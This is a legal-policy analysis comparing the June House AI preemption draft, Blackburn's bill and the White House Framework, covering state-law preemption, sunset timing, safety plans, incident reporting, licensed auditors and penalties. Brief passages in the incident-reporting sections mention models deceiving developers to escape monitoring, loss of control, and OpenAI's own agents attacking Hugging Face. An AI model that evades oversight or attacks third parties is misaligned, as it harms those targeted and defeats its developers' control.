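Blackburn's plan would once have overridden state frontier-safety laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* of December 2025, an earlier summary with the same title as the March one, describes a section 4 that would have required large frontier developers to adopt protocols for catastrophic risk, publish reports about their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In return, the section would have preempted state rules for frontier developers "related to the management of catastrophic risk". SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, all fit that description closely.

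The March summary includes neither the duties nor the override. The March draft has an Energy Department program to evaluate advanced AI systems, but the December plan already included that program in a separate section, so it didn't replace section 4. Blackburn's press release for the March draft doesn't explain the change.

The three state frontier laws would therefore probably survive the March draft. A developer's best remaining argument, implied preemption, seems weak. The draft prohibits a developer from deploying an advanced system before complying with the federal evaluation program, so the developer could claim that Congress had set the conditions for release and that state conditions interfered with them. But a developer can publish a safety plan in California, hire an auditor in Illinois and also cooperate with the Energy Department, and nothing in the March summary suggests that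 complying with the federal program exempts a developer from other rules.

Three months later, at a conference in Washington on 17 June, Blackburn previewed a new version of the bill with a different balance between federal and state power (MLex, 2026). "There is no blanket preemption in this", she said. The bill would override state law only on the subjects it covered, but "States will not be able to legislate on these areas". She named four subjects: children's online safety, protection for content creators, the effects of AI on communities (high electricity rates and job losses), and censorship and bias in the training of AI systems. States would keep their power over consumer protection and other subjects.

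That would reverse the March draft's approach to laws protecting children. The federal rules would become a maximum, and they could override Idaho's chatbot act and state laws on children's use of social media. Colorado's law on automated decisions might survive as consumer protection, unless the bill defined bias in training broadly enough to cover the duties it places on companies that build the tools. Blackburn's speech left these points unresolved and she took no questions afterward, so the comparison below uses the March text.

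### The White House's recommendations

Preemption is the subject of the last of seven parts in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" so as to secure a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also lists three things that states should not do:

- regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon";
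- "unduly burden" Americans' use of AI for activity that would be lawful without AI;
- penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

The recommendation on development resembles section 121 of the June draft but has fewer limits. Section 121 covers work on a model before its release. The White House does not define "AI development," which could include updates after release and the software that surrounds a model, such as filters and user interfaces. On that reading, a state could not regulate a company that built a hiring tool around someone else's unchanged model, although it could under the June draft.

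The recommendation on lawful use depends on whether the same act would be lawful without AI. Suppose a landlord uses AI to choose a tenant. Rejecting applicants because of their race is illegal with or without AI, so a state could still punish it. Choosing the applicant with the steadiest income is generally lawful. If a state made the landlord notify the other applicants only because software did the ranking, it would burden a lawful activity, and the recommendation would cover that requirement if the burden was undue. The disclosure duties in Colorado's law are much like this notice requirement.

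The June draft has no equivalent to the White House's recommendation on misuse. If a fraudster used a public model to write messages impersonating a bank, the state could prosecute the fraudster, but the White House doesn't want it to penalize the developer. The June draft would still allow an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, and the Blackburn draft would create new grounds for suing developers.

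This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the White House's recommendation that states keep enforcing laws of general applicability against "AI developers and users". If the developer in the example had ignored repeated warnings about the fraudster, a state's negligence case would rest on a general law but would also penalize the developer for someone else's crime. Congress could resolve this by allowing liability for a developer's own carelessness but not automatic liability for what users do. It could also read "penalize" narrowly, barring state fines but still letting victims claim damages. California's suit against OpenAI mostly avoids the problem because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

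### What the White House would leave to the states

The Framework's broadest exception is for general laws, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers". A prosecutor could use an ordinary fraud statute against someone who cloned a voice to trick an elderly relative. The exception for child protection is narrower than it first appears, because the Framework's opening part recommends preserving states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even when AI generated the material. Idaho's act applies only to conversational AI, so it might not qualify. Its defenders would have to argue that "particular laws" includes laws on a particular technology.

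The executive order of December 2025 had a broader exception for state child-safety laws than the Framework's, because it didn't require those laws to be general. A bill that copied the order's exception would protect Idaho's act, but one that copied the Framework's might override it.

At the June conference, New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez argued that if existing law were sufficient, there would be no cases of language models helping young people harm themselves and no class actions over algorithmic bias in hiring. The hiring example partly undermines her argument, because plaintiffs can bring class actions only if some existing law gives them a claim. The self-harm example is stronger, because a general law may let a family sue after a death, but it rarely specifies in advance what a chatbot company should do when a teenager mentions suicide.

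States would also keep their zoning laws and their authority over where companies put AI infrastructure. A town could, for example, keep data centers off residential streets. It is less clear whether a state could pause all data center construction, because a pause determines whether companies can build at all rather than where. Maine's legislature passed such a pause in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it that April. The December order's exception was again wider, since it wasn't limited to zoning and placement.

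Finally, states could set requirements for their own use of AI, whether they buy it or use it in services such as policing and public education. California might recover part of SB 53 this way, by refusing to buy AI services from any frontier developer that did not publish a safety plan. But in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law, because the state was in effect regulating labor relations. The White House's exception doesn't bar states from using their purchases to regulate, but a court might infer such a limit unless Congress ruled it out.

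### Why "undue burden" needs a definition

The word "undue" qualifies only some of the White House Framework's recommendations. The Framework also recommends that states not regulate AI development at all, even if the burden is light, and not penalize developers for other people's misuse. The lack of a definition for "undue" therefore matters most for laws on the use of AI, such as Colorado's, and laws on AI products, such as the watermarking requirement in California's SB 942.

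Courts already apply a burden test to state laws under the Constitution's Commerce Clause. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an even-handed state law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. If Congress used the words "undue burden" without defining them, judges might borrow that test, and the new statute would then add little to the arguments companies can already make.

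Judges also disagree about whether they can apply the test. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs. In a passage that two other justices joined, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that judges can weigh economic costs against moral benefits. A court would face the same difficulty in weighing the cost of a disclosure form against a job applicant's interest in knowing why software rejected her.

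Even the cost side is uncertain, because Congress would have to decide whether courts should judge each state's law alone or all of them together. Suppose an annual safety audit costs $2 million and the developer's revenue is $1 billion. One state's audit would take 0.2% of revenue, which hardly looks undue, but separate audits for twenty states would cost $40 million, or 4%. The White House's complaint about fifty "discordant" standards suggests using the total, but then a state's law could become invalid because other states had copied it. The number of laws is still growing, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

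Congress could list the subjects that states may not regulate, as the June draft does, instead of setting a general test. Companies would know sooner which laws still applied, but a list can miss new kinds of burdensome law. Congress could also let a federal agency decide. The White House opposes creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI, so an existing agency would decide, perhaps the Commerce Department, which was assigned to identify "onerous" state laws under the December order. The standard might then change with each administration. If Congress left the decision to the courts, Colorado businesses might wait years to learn whether they had to comply.

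The Framework also recommends that state laws not "act contrary to" the national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". This wording would cause even more trouble in a statute, because almost any rule that slows an AI company could violate it, and the strategy can change without a vote in Congress. Elsewhere in the Framework, the White House warns Congress against "ambiguous standards" on permissible content because they lead to excessive litigation, a warning that applies equally to preemption.

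### The three proposals compared

The table shows the most likely effect of each proposal on the six test-case laws and on three others that show how the proposals differ. The entries for the June draft and the March Blackburn draft apply their clauses as written. The Framework entries assume that Congress enacts a statute close to the White House's wording.

| State law | June draft | Blackburn draft | White House Framework |
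|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Overridden, except perhaps incident reports after release | Kept | Overridden |
| New York RAISE Act | Overridden, except perhaps incident reports and ownership filings | Kept | Overridden |
| Illinois SB 315 | Overridden in most respects | Kept | Overridden |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Overridden | Kept | Overridden |
| California SB 942 (watermarking) | Kept, though Trahan's office expects partial preemption | Kept | Unclear: depends on "undue burden" |
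| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | Kept for businesses that use the tools; unclear for some developers | Kept | Unclear: depends on "undue burden" and "AI development" |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Kept | Kept | Unclear: may not count as a general law |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Kept | Kept as an existing law | Unclear |
| A new state right to sue over digital replicas | Kept | Overridden, with exceptions | Unclear |

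The Framework would override the most state law. It would override roughly what the June draft would, plus state penalties on developers for misuse by third parties and an uncertain number of laws on AI use. How much more it would override depends on the definition of "undue burden". Under a lenient definition, Colorado's disclosures and California's watermarks would survive, and the Framework would differ from the June draft mainly on developers' liability and on how broadly it treats development. The March version of Blackburn's draft would override the least, leaving most state AI laws in force.

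Only the Blackburn draft has a clause that would stop states from creating new rights to sue over digital replicas. The White House Framework suggests that Congress consider a federal right to sue, but it doesn't mention the state laws that already provide one. The June draft would leave states free to regulate the distribution of replicas, since distribution comes after a model's release.

The version Blackburn described in June would also go further than the others on children's safety and on the costs data centers impose on communities. The June draft would bar state rules on developing models, so it would leave state rules on building and powering data centers alone. The White House would preserve local control over where data centers go. It wants Congress to protect households from higher electricity bills, but it doesn't ask Congress to stop states from doing the same.

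## How long would each override last?

The June draft would override state laws for three years from enactment, and most of the duties it places on AI developers would end on the same day. The overrides in the Blackburn draft seem to have no end date, and the White House Framework doesn't recommend one. The moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025 would have lasted ten years. The June draft's bar on state rules would start at once, but the largest developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors.

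### The June draft's timetable

Four sections of the U.S. House draft have the three-year limit. Section 121 overrides state laws, section 111 contains the transparency duties, and section 112 requires audits. Each "shall cease to have effect" after three years "unless Congress acts to reauthorize it". Section 102 has a similar limit. It would establish in statute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that would license the auditors. CAISI already exists and works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The department could therefore keep CAISI open after the three years, but the office would no longer have the power to license auditors.

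The dates in this table are based on the president signing the draft into law on 1 January 2027. They show when the first rules would start, the latest date for each later step, and when the law would expire.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The bar on state development rules, the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model, and whistleblower protection begin |
| 2 March 2027 | The Commerce Department establishes CAISI under the act |
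| 2 June 2027 | The department appoints CAISI's director |
| 30 June 2027 | CAISI opens a channel for reports of safety incidents |
| 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers publish safety plans and retain licensed auditors; CAISI sends its first reports to Congress |
| 1 January 2030 | The bar on state rules, the transparency duties, the audits and CAISI's statutory basis expire |

On these dates, the override would be in force for a full year, a third of its term, before the main federal duties applied.

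Some federal rules would apply from the first day. A developer that released a new frontier model in February 2027 would have to publish a report on it, and could not knowingly mislead readers about catastrophic risk. If the developer discovered a safety incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Other incident reports would have to go through CAISI's channel, which might not open until the end of June.

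These early rules would have less effect in 2027 than in later years. The report on a new model would have to describe the risk assessments the developer carried out under its safety plan, but no federal rule would require a plan until 2028. The whistleblower section protects people who report violations of federal AI law. An engineer who revealed in mid-2027 that her company had ignored its own safety plan might not be protected, because the company may not have broken any federal rule. The section has no expiry date, but it would have the same weakness after 2029, when most of the rules it depends on would be gone.

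The audits could easily start late. CAISI's director would have to write licensing rules, take public comments on them, and then judge each applicant's methods and independence. The draft sets no deadline for any of this. A director who took office on 2 June 2027 would have seven months to finish before large developers had to retain a licensed auditor. If no auditors were licensed by then, the developers could not comply, and the draft has no provision for postponing the duty. The deadline applies only to retaining an auditor, so the first audit report might not arrive until well into 2028.

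State enforcement might start late too. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, an arrangement Trahan's office presents as a partnership, but they would first have to opt in under federal regulations. The draft sets no deadline for those regulations either. California could lose its power to enforce the core of SB 53 on 1 January 2027 and wait a year or more before it could enforce the federal version. In the meantime, only the US Attorney General could sue under the federal rules.

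The effect of the one-year delay before the federal duties begin would vary by state law. California's requirement for a safety plan has been in force since January 2026, so it would lapse for a year before the federal one replaced it. New York's RAISE Act would lose its central duties on the day it was due to start. Illinois would have no gap in safety plans and audits, because its own duties don't begin until 1 January 2028. The delay makes no difference to California's AB 2013, on training data, because the draft has no federal duty to replace it.

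The effect on safety plans might be small. The largest developers have already had to publish plans under California law and would need one again within a year, so few would bother to take theirs down. But the federal law would not require them to update a plan before releasing a more dangerous model in 2027. The sponsors could avoid this by starting the override on the day the safety plans and audits become mandatory. Companies would then follow state rules for one more year, and the override would last two years instead of three.

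### What would happen when the override expired

Section 121 doesn't specify what would happen to the state laws it had displaced. They would probably become enforceable again without new legislation, because a federal override stops a state from enforcing its law but does not repeal it. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a federal bankruptcy act had only suspended Louisiana's insolvency law, which revived when Congress repealed the federal act. SB 53 could revive in the same way on 1 January 2030, unless California had repealed it.

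A company might argue that section 121 permanently ends a state law on model development because it forbids states to "continue in effect" such a law. That seems a poor reading, since the bar itself lasts only three years. A sentence in the draft saying whether these laws take effect again when the bar expires would prevent a lawsuit over the question.

The revived laws might be badly out of date. Section 121 also forbids states to "establish" development rules, which probably covers amendments, so SB 53 would return with the definitions California gave it in 2025. A legislature might try to pass a new law in 2029 that took effect the day after the override expired. It is unclear whether that would count as establishing a law during the ban. A cautious state would wait until 2030, and might then need most of a year to pass the law and give companies time to prepare.

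The Justice Department could still seek penalties after the federal rules expire. Under a general federal statute, the expiry of a temporary law does not cancel liability already incurred under it, so the department could sue in 2030 over a violation in 2029. Continuing duties, however, would apparently end with the rules. Developers and auditors would have to keep their audit records for five years, but the section containing that duty would expire sooner, so it seems a company that finished an audit in July 2028 could destroy the records after 18 months. The draft's exemption of audit reports from freedom-of-information requests would presumably expire as well, although the ordinary exemption for trade secrets would still protect much of their content.

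The freeze on state laws and the federal requirements would expire together, as Broadband Breakfast reports, but Congress could renew them separately because each section has its own sunset clause. It could extend the override and let the audits lapse, or the reverse, much as it kept the internet tax ban but not the grandfather clause. Sponsors who wanted to tie the two together could provide that section 121 has effect only while sections 111 and 112 do.

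### The Blackburn draft and the White House Framework

Senator Marsha Blackburn's official summary of her March draft gives no end date for any of its overrides, and Latham & Watkins reports none in its review of the draft. The summary uses the word "sunsets" only for the repeal of Section 230. Her December 2025 plan would have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk, and its summary gives no time limit either.

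The lack of a time limit matters most for digital replicas, because a new state right to sue over a cloned voice would remain preempted until Congress changed the law. It matters less for children's online safety and chatbots, where the March draft lets states go further than the federal rules.

The Blackburn draft would mostly avoid the June draft's delay between overriding state laws and imposing federal duties. Unless a provision sets another date, the whole act would take effect 180 days after enactment, which would be 30 June 2027 on the timetable used above. Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) notes that the Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment, and no additional money, to build its program for evaluating advanced AI systems. That deadline would fall on 1 April 2027, nine months before the June draft's deadline for safety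 plans. A deadline that short could produce a program that exists mainly on paper. Since developers could not deploy an advanced system until they had met the program's requirements, a slow start might also delay releases.

The White House Framework doesn't mention a time limit, so a bill with a three-year sunset would not contradict it. But its reasoning suggests a permanent override. It says Congress should stop states from regulating AI development because development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. If that justifies displacing state law in 2027, it will still do so in 2030. The June draft gives a similar reason. Its findings describe model development as a matter "requiring uniform Federal oversight", which doesn't explain why the uniformity should end after three years.

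### The arguments over a temporary override

The sponsors' main argument for a sunset is that it would make Congress return to the subject. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says in its FAQ that the three-year limit would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue" and to consider new case law and changes in the technology. Broadband Breakfast reports that the sponsors also hope to make the freeze politically workable by offering federal safety duties in return and limiting it to three years instead of ten.

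A sunset is a real concession to state legislators who distrust preemption, because supporters of preemption would have to get a new bill through both chambers to keep it in force. Under a permanent override, people who wanted to restore the states' powers would have to pass a bill instead. If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, supporters would have to win an extension by the end of 2029, in a Congress elected in November 2028 and with a new president in office.

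However, three years may be too short for Congress to learn much. CAISI's first reports on safety incidents and on gaps in its powers would be due on 1 January 2028, which is also the deadline for hiring auditors, so they could contain little or nothing from the audits. The January 2029 reports would be the first to draw on a year of audits. Congress would then have twelve months to study the results and pass a new law. There might be even less case law to learn from, since a court case over the phrase "specifically regulating" that began in 2027 could easily continue after the clause expired.

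Companies have their own reason to dislike a short term. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies greater uniformity as one of the sponsors' aims, and a three-year override would provide it only temporarily. A developer that dismantled its compliance program for SB 53 in 2027 might have to rebuild it by 2030. A prudent company would keep at least an outline of the program running, and so lose much of the saving that preemption is supposed to provide. In their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan present bipartisan support as the way to make AI policy last, an idea that the sunset would test almost immediately.

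The short term could also weaken the audits. A firm that wanted to become a licensed auditor would need expert staff, testing methods and proof of its independence from the AI industry. It would make that investment for a handful of large customers and about two years of guaranteed work. Illinois's annual audits might provide some business after 2029, if the state's law revived. Congress could make the investment safer by giving the audits a longer term, without extending the override.

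It is also uncertain whether Congress would renew an override. A state that accepted a three-year override could end up with a much longer one, as happened with the internet tax ban. The June draft would itself renew another law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats. Section 301 would extend that act from 2025 to 2035, according to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The sponsors proposed this extension in June 2026, after the 2025 end date Congress had set. This is some evidence that Congress returns to expiring laws, but much weaker evidence that it does so on time. If Congress renewed the June draft's override late, state laws could come back into force for a few months and then be suspended again.

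Critics of preemption object even to a temporary override. Route Fifty found that state leaders fear they would be unable to limit the technology's worst effects. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complains in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the draft would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling. A sunset guarantees an eventual vote on that ceiling, but until then states couldn't adopt stricter rules, even if the federal ones proved too weak in the second year.

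The recent history of the frontier laws supports these critics. If a three-year freeze had begun when California acted in 2025, Illinois could not have required the outside audits that the June draft also adopts. The federal rules would be slower to change. The Commerce Department could write rules on how developers assess catastrophic risk, but CAISI could only recommend new definitions of a frontier model or developer, and Congress would have to enact them. During the three years, states would depend on Congress to address dangers that arise before a model's release.

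## What would the Great American AI Act require of AI developers?

Title I of the June U.S. House of Representatives draft would require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report on each new frontier model, tell the government about safety incidents and open their records to licensed auditors. No company would need the government's permission to release a model. A company's duties would depend on how much computing power it has used to train a model and on its revenue.

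### Which companies would have duties

Title I applies to a developer once it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Later training by the same developer counts toward the threshold for a frontier model, which is 10^26 computing operations. A model first trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier model if its developer used another 0.2 × 10^26 to fine-tune it.

The other test is gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue must publish a report with each release and report safety incidents. One with more than $500 million must also publish a safety plan and hire auditors (ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, 2026). McGuireWoods (2026) expects the heavier duties to affect only a small number of leading developers.

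All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. A university with $2 billion in tuition, grants and hospital income would be a large frontier developer if it trained one frontier model, even if it never sold access to it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, avoids this result by exempting academic research at accredited universities in the state. The revenue test can also miss a well-funded company. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a July 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, an AI lab with over $3 billion in funding and no revenue. The lab would have no obligations under these sections even if it had trained a frontier model.

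The draft counts affiliates' revenue toward a company's total, but it defines affiliates as entities connected "through an intermediary". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers control exercised "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal definition would ignore a parent company that owns its AI lab directly. This looks like a drafting error, but it could let a well-funded lab with little revenue of its own escape the duties.

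### The safety plan and the release report

A large developer would have to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. The plan would have to explain how the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests its models for them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have to cover outside evaluators, the protection of model weights from theft, the response to safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will evade the developer's oversight. The developer would have to review the plan every year and publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

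Most of this comes from California's SB 53, in places almost word for word. The federal list goes from assessing a danger to reviewing the results, leaving out California's item on how the developer applies mitigations. The draft's definition of a safety plan does mention mitigation, so the omission may have little effect.

The important addition in the June draft is that the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety plans, as well as thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a plan that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. New York can demand somewhat more, because the RAISE Act requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and lets a state office write rules. Bullock doubts that an office in New York's financial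 regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

A frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time the model is released. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions, the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer with $100 million in revenue would have to publish this report too. But the draft requires it to report only assessments made under a safety plan, which a company of that size doesn't need to have, so its report might contain nothing on catastrophic risk.

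A developer must also publish a report when it changes a model's deployment in a way that requires a new risk assessment. The draft gives publishing the model's weights as one example. The LessWrong essay objects that the developer could publish the report and the weights on the same day, even though downloaded weights can't be recalled. It suggests a waiting period like the 30 days US law requires before large mergers. It also points out that a developer could test one version of a model and release another, because the report doesn't have to identify the exact weights. Registering a digital fingerprint of the tested weights would solve this at almost no cost.

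The draft's ban on false statements is narrower than the one in California's SB 53. It applies only to release reports, and only to statements the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a frontier developer makes them, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. An executive who lied to a newspaper about a model's test results could put the company in breach of SB 53 but not of the draft, though general consumer protection law might still apply.

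### Safety incidents

All frontier developers would have 15 days to tell the Commerce Department's CAISI about a "critical safety incident". Such an incident occurs when someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the model's risk-mitigation measures fail, or the developer loses control of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

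The draft would require developers to report incidents to CAISI even if nobody is hurt. California and New York count stolen weights and loss of control only if they cause death or injury, so the draft would give the government earlier warning. But it may require too many reports. Read literally, it means a developer would have to report a safeguard failure whenever a user tricks a chatbot into answering a question it should refuse. The sponsors could limit the duty to failures that noticeably increase catastrophic risk.

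California and New York require developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The draft leaves out this kind of incident, although many such cases would count under it as failed safeguards. If the monitoring caught the deception in time, the safeguards would have worked, and the developer might not have to report it under the draft.

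The July attack on Hugging Face shows how the federal rule would work. The LessWrong essay classifies the attack as both a failure of safeguards and a loss of control. The rule would have required OpenAI to send CAISI a confidential report within 15 days, but OpenAI could have kept using the models without telling the public about the attack. Because nobody was injured, SB 53 may not have required a report unless the agents' conduct met the state's definition of deception.

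The draft drops a duty found in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The draft directs CAISI to open a channel for such reports but doesn't require anyone to use it. Both states already provide for such a channel, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes the draft's as an addition to state law. The missing requirement matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released.

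### Licensed auditors

Large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI, to audit them every six months. The auditor would check whether the developer was following the law and its own safety plan. It would also judge whether the plan and the safeguards were good enough, which goes beyond the annual compliance audit in Illinois.

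The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It can impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, but the auditor must disclose any material limits in its report to CAISI. The developer then has 30 days to send CAISI its response, along with the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. If a model shows an unexpected capability between audits and an earlier finding no longer holds, the auditor has seven days to notify CAISI and the developer has another seven days to reply. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the audit reports. The public would see only CAISI's summaries of findings across the industry.

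Bullock thinks the draft's most important advantage over the state laws may be that the federal government can write complex rules. In Illinois, AI companies hire and pay their own auditors and the state has no explicit power to write audit rules, so he expects auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Under the federal draft, CAISI would have to write rules on licensing, conflicts of interest and the minimum requirements for an audit. Developers would still choose their auditors, but CAISI would have to revoke the license of any auditor whose methods became obsolete or that approved models whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate. CAISI would also have to decide what it means for an auditor to be independent of the AI industry when all its audit customers are AI developers.

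The auditors would be almost completely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious physical injury, only in federal court, and only with clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's "willful misconduct" caused it. An auditor that followed the act and CAISI's rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the auditor, even if the auditor had knowingly approved useless safeguards. These rules come from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and the act's text still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim.

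Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable, because no small testing firm could insure itself against a disaster costing billions. But according to Bullock, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage companies in Illinois from hiring rubber-stamp auditors. The federal draft would remove most of auditors' risk of being sued and rely instead on the threat of losing a license. It sets no fine for an auditor that misrepresents its findings, although knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. The immunity does not cover developers.

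CAISI would therefore need enough staff to judge the quality of audits. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan calls this an order of magnitude more than the current $15 million, but it is about seven times as much. CAISI could also charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs. It could pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, which is more than the normal civil service scale allows but far less than a leading AI lab can offer.

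### When are safeguards good enough?

The auditors would apply a standard the draft calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer would meet it if its safeguards ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The FRONTIER Act also defines this term.

The calculation is simple in principle. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. Now suppose another $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of disaster to 0.5%. It would reduce expected losses by $5 billion, fifty times its cost, but the standard doesn't require it because the model already passes. Ordinary negligence law is often stricter, because courts ask whether a further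 precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent.

The test could also count the same benefits several times. The draft has auditors assess the safeguards separately for three risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and models that evade control. If each risk carried an expected loss of $20 billion, a model with $50 billion in benefits would pass all three assessments, even though the total expected loss was $60 billion. The sponsors could prevent this by requiring auditors to add up the risks.

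Real auditors would not have such figures. Nobody can measure the probability that a new model will help someone make a biological weapon, and the draft doesn't specify whose benefits count or how to compare them with deaths. The LessWrong essay compares the system to Sarbanes-Oxley audits of financial controls, in which managers design the controls and an outside firm judges them. It warns that such judgments tend to become box-checking when the standard has no firm minimum.

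Several parties would share the judgment. The developer would decide first, by setting its thresholds and choosing whether to release the model. The auditor would then assess that decision, using methods CAISI had approved when it licensed the auditor. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the IVO model, writes that CAISI would set the level of acceptable risk, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Her account gives CAISI a more direct role than the bill's text does. The bill defines acceptable mitigation, and CAISI would influence how auditors apply that definition through its licenses and audit rules, but would not approve individual models.

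### Could anyone stop a release?

Hadfield also writes that state or federal attorneys general could go to court to keep a product off the market if an auditor judged it too dangerous. The LessWrong essay, by contrast, concludes that nothing in the draft prevents deployment. The draft's text is closer to the essay's reading, with one important exception.

A court could order a developer to comply with the sections on transparency and audits. But neither section requires a developer's safeguards to be adequate. If an auditor found them inadequate, it would report this to CAISI and recommend changes, and the developer would have to describe the actions it had taken, "if any". The audit section sets fines for failing to hire an auditor, refusing access, omitting or falsifying the response to an audit, and destroying records. It sets no fine for ignoring the auditor's advice or missing the seven-day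 deadline to answer an urgent warning. Bullock considers this lack of a clear enforcement power one of the draft's main defects.

The exception is the developer's own safety plan, which the draft makes binding. If a company's plan promised not to release a model that could help make biological weapons until certain safeguards had passed a test, an attorney general could ask a court to enforce that promise. The company could avoid this by promising less or by changing the plan first. Because developers have 30 days to publish a change, a literal reading would let the company drop the promise, release the model the next day and publish the new plan weeks later. Requiring developers to publish changes before relying on them would prevent this.

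The Commerce Department might create another exception by writing binding risk thresholds into its rules. In discussing the audit section, Bullock warns that courts have become skeptical of agencies that claim major powers under general rulemaking clauses. Congress could avoid that dispute by explicitly barring developers from releasing a model whose safeguards an auditor has found inadequate, perhaps with a right to appeal to CAISI.

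The government already has some power to stop a release under other laws, and the June draft would not remove it. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users to avoid breaking the order. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* cites the episode as an example of the uncertainty caused by the lack of a clear statute. The draft would give officials better information for such decisions but would not create a new procedure for making them.

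### Penalties and enforcement

A frontier developer that broke the transparency rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one. Large developers that broke the audit rules listed above would face the same maximum.

Suppose a large developer released a frontier model on 1 March 2029 and published the required report on 10 April, 40 days late. It also discovered a safety incident on 1 March and told CAISI on 15 April, 30 days after the deadline. The Act's maximum penalty would be $40 million for the first violation and $30 million for the second, or $70 million in total. California's SB 53 does not multiply penalties by the number of days, so the maximum there would apparently be $2 million for both violations. In New York, the maximum would be $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for the second.

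The Future of Privacy Forum suggests the federal penalties may be less strict than the states', because it reads the draft as capping the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. That cap applies to each violation separately, so the penalties for several violations add up, as in the example. State penalties would be higher mainly for repeated violations that last only a day, such as a second false statement in New York.

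Even the federal maximum is small for the richest companies. The LessWrong essay calculates that a full year of one violation would cost $365 million, or about 1% of revenue for a company earning $30 billion. The essay instead proposes a daily maximum of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever is greater. For the same company, that would be $30 million a day, or almost $11 billion a year. But the draft's maximum could ruin a developer with $60 million in revenue, though a court could set a lower amount. California and New York impose these fines only on large developers, so the draft would add a financial penalty for the middle group.

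The US Attorney General could sue for penalties and court orders. A state attorney general who had opted in could do the same after notifying the federal government. The state could not sue a company over a violation while a federal case against the company over that violation was pending. If the state had sued first, its case would stop when the federal one began and would resume only if the court dismissed the federal claims without a binding decision on their merits.

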